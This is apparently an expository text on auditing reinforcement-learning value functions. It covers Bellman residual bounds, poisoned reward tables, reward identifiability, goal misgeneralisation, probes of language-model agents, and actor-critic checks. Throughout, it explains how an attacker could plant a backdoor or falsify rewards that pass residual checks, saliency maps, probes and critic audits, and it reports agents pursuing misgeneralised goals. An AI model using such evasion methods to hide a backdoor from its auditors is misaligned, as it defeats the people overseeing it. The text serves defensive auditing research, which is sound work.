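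e(s,a) = Q(s,a) − [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)]

Only the correct values, Q*, have a residual of 0 in every entry. Let C be the largest residual in a table, ignoring signs, and D the largest error, |Q − Q*|. The error in any entry has two parts. One is the entry's own residual, which is at most C. The other comes from errors in the next state's values. If every value in a row is within D of the correct one, the row's maximum is too, and discounting reduces this to γD. Therefore

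D ≤ C + γD, so D ≤ C/(1 − γ)

A largest residual of 0.1 allows an error of 1 when γ is 0.9, and 10 when γ is 0.99.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the largest absolute Bellman residual for a fixed policy's estimated values is C, the largest error in those values is between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). It also shows that some value function always reaches the upper bound. For example, adding 10 to every correct value at γ = 0.99 gives a residual of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 everywhere. At that γ, a largest residual of 0.1 could go with a largest error anywhere from about 0.05 to 10.

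Adding 10 to every value does not harm a greedy agent, because the actions stay in the same order, but other errors of the same size could be disastrous. A greedy agent's return can fall short of the best possible by up to 2C/(1 − γ), because its table may undervalue the best policy by C/(1 − γ) and overvalue its own by the same amount.

On Frozen Lake, an auditor who knows the rules can calculate all 64 residuals instantly. They will rarely all be zero, even without an attack, because a table that is still learning contains random errors. Taking the maximum of noisy values also biases the update targets upwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates this bias for a small engine-replacement problem, in which the true values of two actions differ by only 0.23. If the estimates of those values have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of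 0.5, the larger estimate is on average 0.18 above the larger true value.

### Trusted rewards

A table can have zero residuals and still lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In the poisoned two-state table, moving has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9, with γ = 0.9. The best next value is always 10, so its discounted value adds 9 to every target.

| Action | Stored value | Target with false rewards | Target with true rewards |
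|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Stay | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

Every residual is 0 under the false rewards and has magnitude 1 under the true ones, so an auditor who takes the rewards from the agent's training records will find nothing wrong. The audit needs rewards that the attacker could not change, such as the designer's written rule or a separate measurement. It also needs trustworthy transitions, which rules out a simulator supplied by the attacker.

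Each stored value is off by only 1, but the agent moves at every step and earns nothing, while an agent that always stayed would have a return of 10. The loss is much larger than the error in the values because the agent repeats the same mistake forever.

An auditor who trusts the transition probabilities can also run the calculation in reverse:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

For the poisoned table, this gives a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying. A designer who meant the agent to stay would see the problem immediately, even without a record of the rewards. The same calculation works for a network at any state where the auditor knows the possible next states, but there may be far too many states to check.

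### Entries missing from the records

An auditor without a model of the environment can check a value function only against the recorded transitions. Even a table of four entries can pass this check while being badly wrong. In the engine example, the policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, but the records contain no replacement at high mileage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets the value for that missing case 10 too high and solves the Bellman equations for the other three values.

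| Mileage and action | In the records | Correct value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | Yes | 5.34 | 13.53 |
| Low, replace | Yes | 4.31 | 11.67 |
| High, keep | Yes | 4.08 | 13.08 |
| High, replace | No | 4.31 | 14.31 |

All three recorded entries have a residual of 0, although their errors range from 7.36 to 9. Checking the fourth entry would reveal the problem. Replacing the engine leads to the same state at either mileage, so the fourth entry's target is 11.67 and its residual is 2.64.

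An attacker could exploit this gap by changing one entry that the records don't cover. If the agent keeps learning from the same records, its updates will make the other entries consistent with the false one, and their residuals will shrink to 0. A visit count would at least show the auditor which entry had no data.

### Small residuals in networks

A network's residuals can be small because errors cancel. Write Δ for the error in a value. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy,

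residual = Δ(s,a) − γ × (average Δ at the next step)

At γ = 0.99, a network whose values are all 100 too high has a residual of size 1 in every state. A network whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has residuals that average about 1 in size, although its errors are a hundred times smaller. Networks are prone to the first kind of error because successive states tend to look alike, so the values the network assigns them rise and fall together.

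To measure the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues used two methods to train networks to estimate the value of an expert policy on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both the current value and the next one to bring them closer. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the current value, moving it towards a target from a frozen copy of the network. The table shows results for records in which half of the actions were random. Each cell gives the mean squared residual, then the average error as a percentage of the average true value.

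| Robot | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 / 50% | 144 / 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 / 63% | 170 / 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 / 43% | 35 / 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 / 56% | 343 / 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 / 63% | 484 / 10% |

An auditor who chose the network with the smaller residual would have picked the less accurate one every time. Smaller residuals did go with smaller errors when the records came from the expert policy itself and the auditor compared only networks trained by the same method.

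*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a similar test on an investment problem where the records covered 11 of the 4,795 state-action pairs. Residual minimisation reached a residual about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation did, but their average errors were almost identical, at 7.38 and 7.31. Both networks chose the best action in only 6% to 8% of states.

Averages also hide rare errors. Suppose a network has a residual of 10 at one state in a million and 0 at all the others. The mean residual is 0.00001, but at γ = 0.9 at least one value must be wrong by about 5.3 or more. A random sample of 10,000 states would miss that state 99% of the time. An attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a state that rarely occurs.

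### Random outcomes

Estimating a residual is harder still when the same action can have different results. The temporal-difference error from a single recorded transition combines the residual with random variation in the outcome. For example, an agent might move from a starting state to a good or bad state with equal probability and no reward, then receive a reward of 10 in the good state or 0 in the bad one. At γ = 0.9, the correct values are 4.5 for the starting state, 10 for the good state and 0 for the bad one.

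With these values, the squared error at the start is 4.5² = 20.25, whichever way the agent goes, and there is no error afterwards. If the good and bad states are instead given false values of 8 and 2, and the start stays at 4.5, the squared errors are 2.7² at the start and 2² afterwards, which add up to 11.29. The false values give a lower total error because they make the outcome look less uncertain than it is.

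An auditor with a simulator can avoid this problem by trying the same action twice from the same state and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one, so that chance errors cancel on average. Recorded data rarely contain two such samples. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) propose a method that doesn't need them. It compares several candidate networks. For each one, it multiplies the temporal-difference errors by the difference between that network's values and another candidate's, then averages the products over held-out transitions. The averaging tends to cancel chance errors but not systematic ones.

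This method has guarantees relative to the best candidate available, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the test data. If the attacker poisoned the rewards in both the training and test data, the method will favour the candidate that learned the false rewards most accurately.

Calibration is a less demanding test. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan (2025) calls a value function calibrated if states with similar predicted values have update targets that match the prediction on average. A critic could pass while assigning a value of 5 to a hundred states, half with targets of 0 and half with targets of 10. The test would detect a critic that overestimated values overall, but an attacker could evade it by raising some values and lowering others.

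### Bounds over every state

In some problems, an auditor can bound a network's residual everywhere instead of checking it only at sampled points. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) does this for networks that learn which states can lead a system into a given region, such as an unsafe one. A solver searches the whole domain for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, the network trains further and the solver searches again. When no such point exists, the limit holds everywhere. For control problems with known equations of motion, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) converts a bound on the residual into a bound on how far a controller is from optimal.

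A problem's structure can also make it possible to compute the largest residual over all states without listing them. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) considers environments described by many variables, where the value function is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on only a few. The largest residual can then be computed by eliminating one variable at a time.

These methods need a mathematical model of the environment, and solver-based checks take a lot of computation. An Atari game played from the screen provides no such model, so sampling is still the practical way to audit agents like the one Mnih and colleagues built.

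### What values reveal about goals

A Q-value combines the rewards, the environment's dynamics and the policy the agent will follow. Many combinations of these give the same number, so even a correct value function does not directly show the agent's goals. For example, at γ = 0.9, a value of 10 could come from a reward of 1 at every step forever or a single reward of 10 now.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that an auditor can't detect from a given kind of data, however much is available. One such change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action wins or loses a game with equal probability, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing gives the same Q-value as a reward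 of 5 either way. The reversed Bellman equation recovers only the average of 5, so an auditor can't tell whether the designer rewarded winning. The two reward functions would give different Q-values if the odds changed.

Potential shaping changes the values but not the best policy. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, so every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s) and the actions keep the same ranking. The table applies this to the unpoisoned two-state example, with Φ equal to 5 in A and 0 in B.

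| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −5 | 9 | 4 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |

Staying is still the better action in both states, although the reward of 4.5 for moving from B to A looks like an attempt to lure the agent away from B. An auditor who looked only at individual rewards might therefore raise a false alarm, but could not distinguish the two reward functions by looking only at behaviour.

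### Early work on learned rewards

Some agents learn from a reward function that is a neural network, trained on human judgements or recorded rewards. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find out what such networks depend on. They made guesses from saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affect the output, and then tested those guesses on edited inputs.

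In one gridworld, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and its marker then covered the goal. The learned reward matched the true one in training, but a saliency map suggested that the reward network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by deleting the goal from the image, after which the network output a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal. If some object removed all the goals, an agent trained on this learned reward would go straight to that object.

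In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most on the score display. The score changes as soon as the agent earns a point, so the network could detect a reward from the display alone. Someone able to alter those few pixels could therefore have forged rewards.

A large change in a reward does not always change the policy. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the gridworld, the learned reward differed greatly from the true one, but agents trained on it performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also warn that tools such as saliency maps can create a false sense of security. A saliency map describes the network's response to one input, and blurring parts of an image can't reveal a response to a trigger that the image doesn't contain.

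In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried to remove irrelevant differences from a reward function before inspecting it. Their method searches for the potential Φ that makes the reward function as simple as possible, for example by minimising the average size of the rewards. In the two-state example, the four shaped rewards have a total size of 11, and a suitable potential reduces this to 2. The result isn't unique, since rewards of 0 for staying and −1 for moving have the same total size as the original 1 and 0.

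In a gridworld, the method recovered simple rewards from deliberately complicated versions. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences remained noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors and not just shaping. Poisoning that changes the best policy would also survive the method, because potential shaping can't undo it. But a false reward that applies only in rare states adds little to the average, so an auditor could easily overlook it.

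### Editing one feature at a time

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) gave edited inputs to a critic. Their PPO agent had trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 for each point of health it gained or lost.

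Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made versions of each with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. They counted a success only if the critic gave the highest value to the version with both. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would value a diamond even without the pickaxe.

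| Expected result | Cases tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value with both diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Highest value with both iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Higher value for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Lower value with an inventory from late in the episode | 10,000 | 89.1% |

The last result shows that the critic treats a full inventory as a sign that little reward remains, because each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory. This shortcut is usually right, but someone who could add items to the agent's observed inventory might lower the critic's value estimates without changing anything else.

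These tests check only the order of values, so a critic could pass with every value 50 too high. The diamond, iron and plant states all came from moments just before a success, so the results don't show how well the critic judges more distant opportunities. The tester also has to think of the right feature to edit, and none of these four tests would find a backdoor that responded to a rare arrangement of tiles. With a small table, a tester could try every possible edit by looking up the corresponding rows.

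The agent also ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava, which its designers had not intended. Gradual health loss reduced its reward, but death in lava did not, and the critic gave a negative value to 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. These low values were consistent with the rewards used in training, so a residual check that trusted those rewards might have found nothing wrong. After Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

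### Goals that differ outside training

An agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one in every training environment but not elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the trained agents kept running to the right when the coin was somewhere else. An audit on training levels would find correct values and successful behaviour. An attacker could exploit the learned goal by moving the coin, without tampering with the agent.

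A tabular agent whose state includes the coin's position would fail differently, and its visit counts would show that the rows for new positions are untrained. If the designer left the coin's position out of the state, the table would send the agent to the right, just as the network does.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may fail to correct such goals. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 of 1,000 levels. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end loses only 0.1% of the average return, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest expected gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, so the loss on the one exceptional level counts in full. In gridworld tests, regret-based methods misgeneralised less, though they did not always find the minimax regret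 policy.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then placed 276 pairs of objects in mazes and recorded which object in each pair each agent reached first.

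The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and with these scores they could predict the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second.

The latent policy gradients model gives each feature a weight and raises the weights of the target's features until they add up to a fixed level. In a simplified version, the level is 2 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. A black cross then starts with a total of 1, so training on it adds 0.5 to each of its features. "Cross" ends at 1.5, "red" at 1 and "black" at 0.5. The agent now prefers red to black, although its latest target was black.

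The full model also allows for features that affect one another and describes 298 agents with 57 fitted numbers. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and each agent came from a single training run in one kind of maze. As an audit, the method also depends on an accurate training history, because it would make the wrong prediction if an attacker had added an unrecorded stage.

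### Values an agent doesn't act on

An agent's internal activations can contain accurate information about which action is better even when the agent takes the worse one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in three language models. The models navigated a 5-by-5 grid, seeing only neighbouring cells, or shopped on WebShop, a simulated website.

Luo and colleagues trained probes, linear formulas that predict the relative values of actions from a model's activations. In the grid, they took the correct values from the shortest route on the part of the map revealed so far. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that point. The table shows how often the probe ranked the actions correctly while the model chose the worse one, and how results changed when the researchers altered activations to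 favour the probe's choice.

| Model | Grid: probe right, action wrong | Grid: success before and after | WebShop: probe right, action wrong | WebShop: reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% / 30% | 43.9% | 0.473 / 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% / 64% | 39.8% | 0.417 / 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% / 68% | 39.8% | 0.358 / 0.452 |

In the grid, the action was right and the probe wrong in less than 2% of cases. The probe also worked where an obstacle forced a detour, so it was not simply measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

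Changing the activations along the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A method based on pairs of similar situations, such as the same map with one cell marked free or blocked, worked better. It measured how the activations differed within each pair and applied that kind of change. A direction that is good for reading values is therefore not necessarily one the model uses to choose actions.

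A correct probe reading shows that the network contains information about value, but not that this information affects behaviour. An attacker could therefore change the later computations that select an action without changing the reading. An auditor also has to train the probe on examples with known values, and the probe may give meaningless readings if a trigger produces activations unlike any in those examples.

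### A sound critic beside a compromised actor

In an actor-critic agent, an attacker can easily hide a backdoor from an audit of the value function, because the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training. If the attacker edits only weights that the critic doesn't use, such as the actor's output layer, the critic's outputs stay the same. It would still pass every residual check and counterfactual test that it passed before, even though the actor now responds to a trigger. Changes to layers that the two share might show up in the critic's values.

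An auditor can look for disagreement between the actor and the critic. For each possible action, a simulator gives the reward and the next state, and the critic gives that state's value. If the reward and value add up to 8 for moving left and 3 for moving right, but the actor moves right, the auditor should investigate. The disagreement does not prove tampering. In the CoinRun experiment, nobody had attacked the actor or the critic, but the critic gave the highest values to states where the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, while the actor went past the wall if it could.

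Another check compares the critic's predictions with the agent's actual returns. A triggered actor would get much lower returns than the critic predicted. But both checks work only if the trigger appears during the audit.

A greedy tabular agent has no separate actor, so its values should fully determine its actions. An auditor can check a log of its states and actions for any action that did not have the highest value in its row at the time. Unless the agent was deliberately exploring, any such action points to a fault or an attack between the table and the motors. This check would not detect a false observation, because the agent would still have taken the highest-valued action in the row it read.
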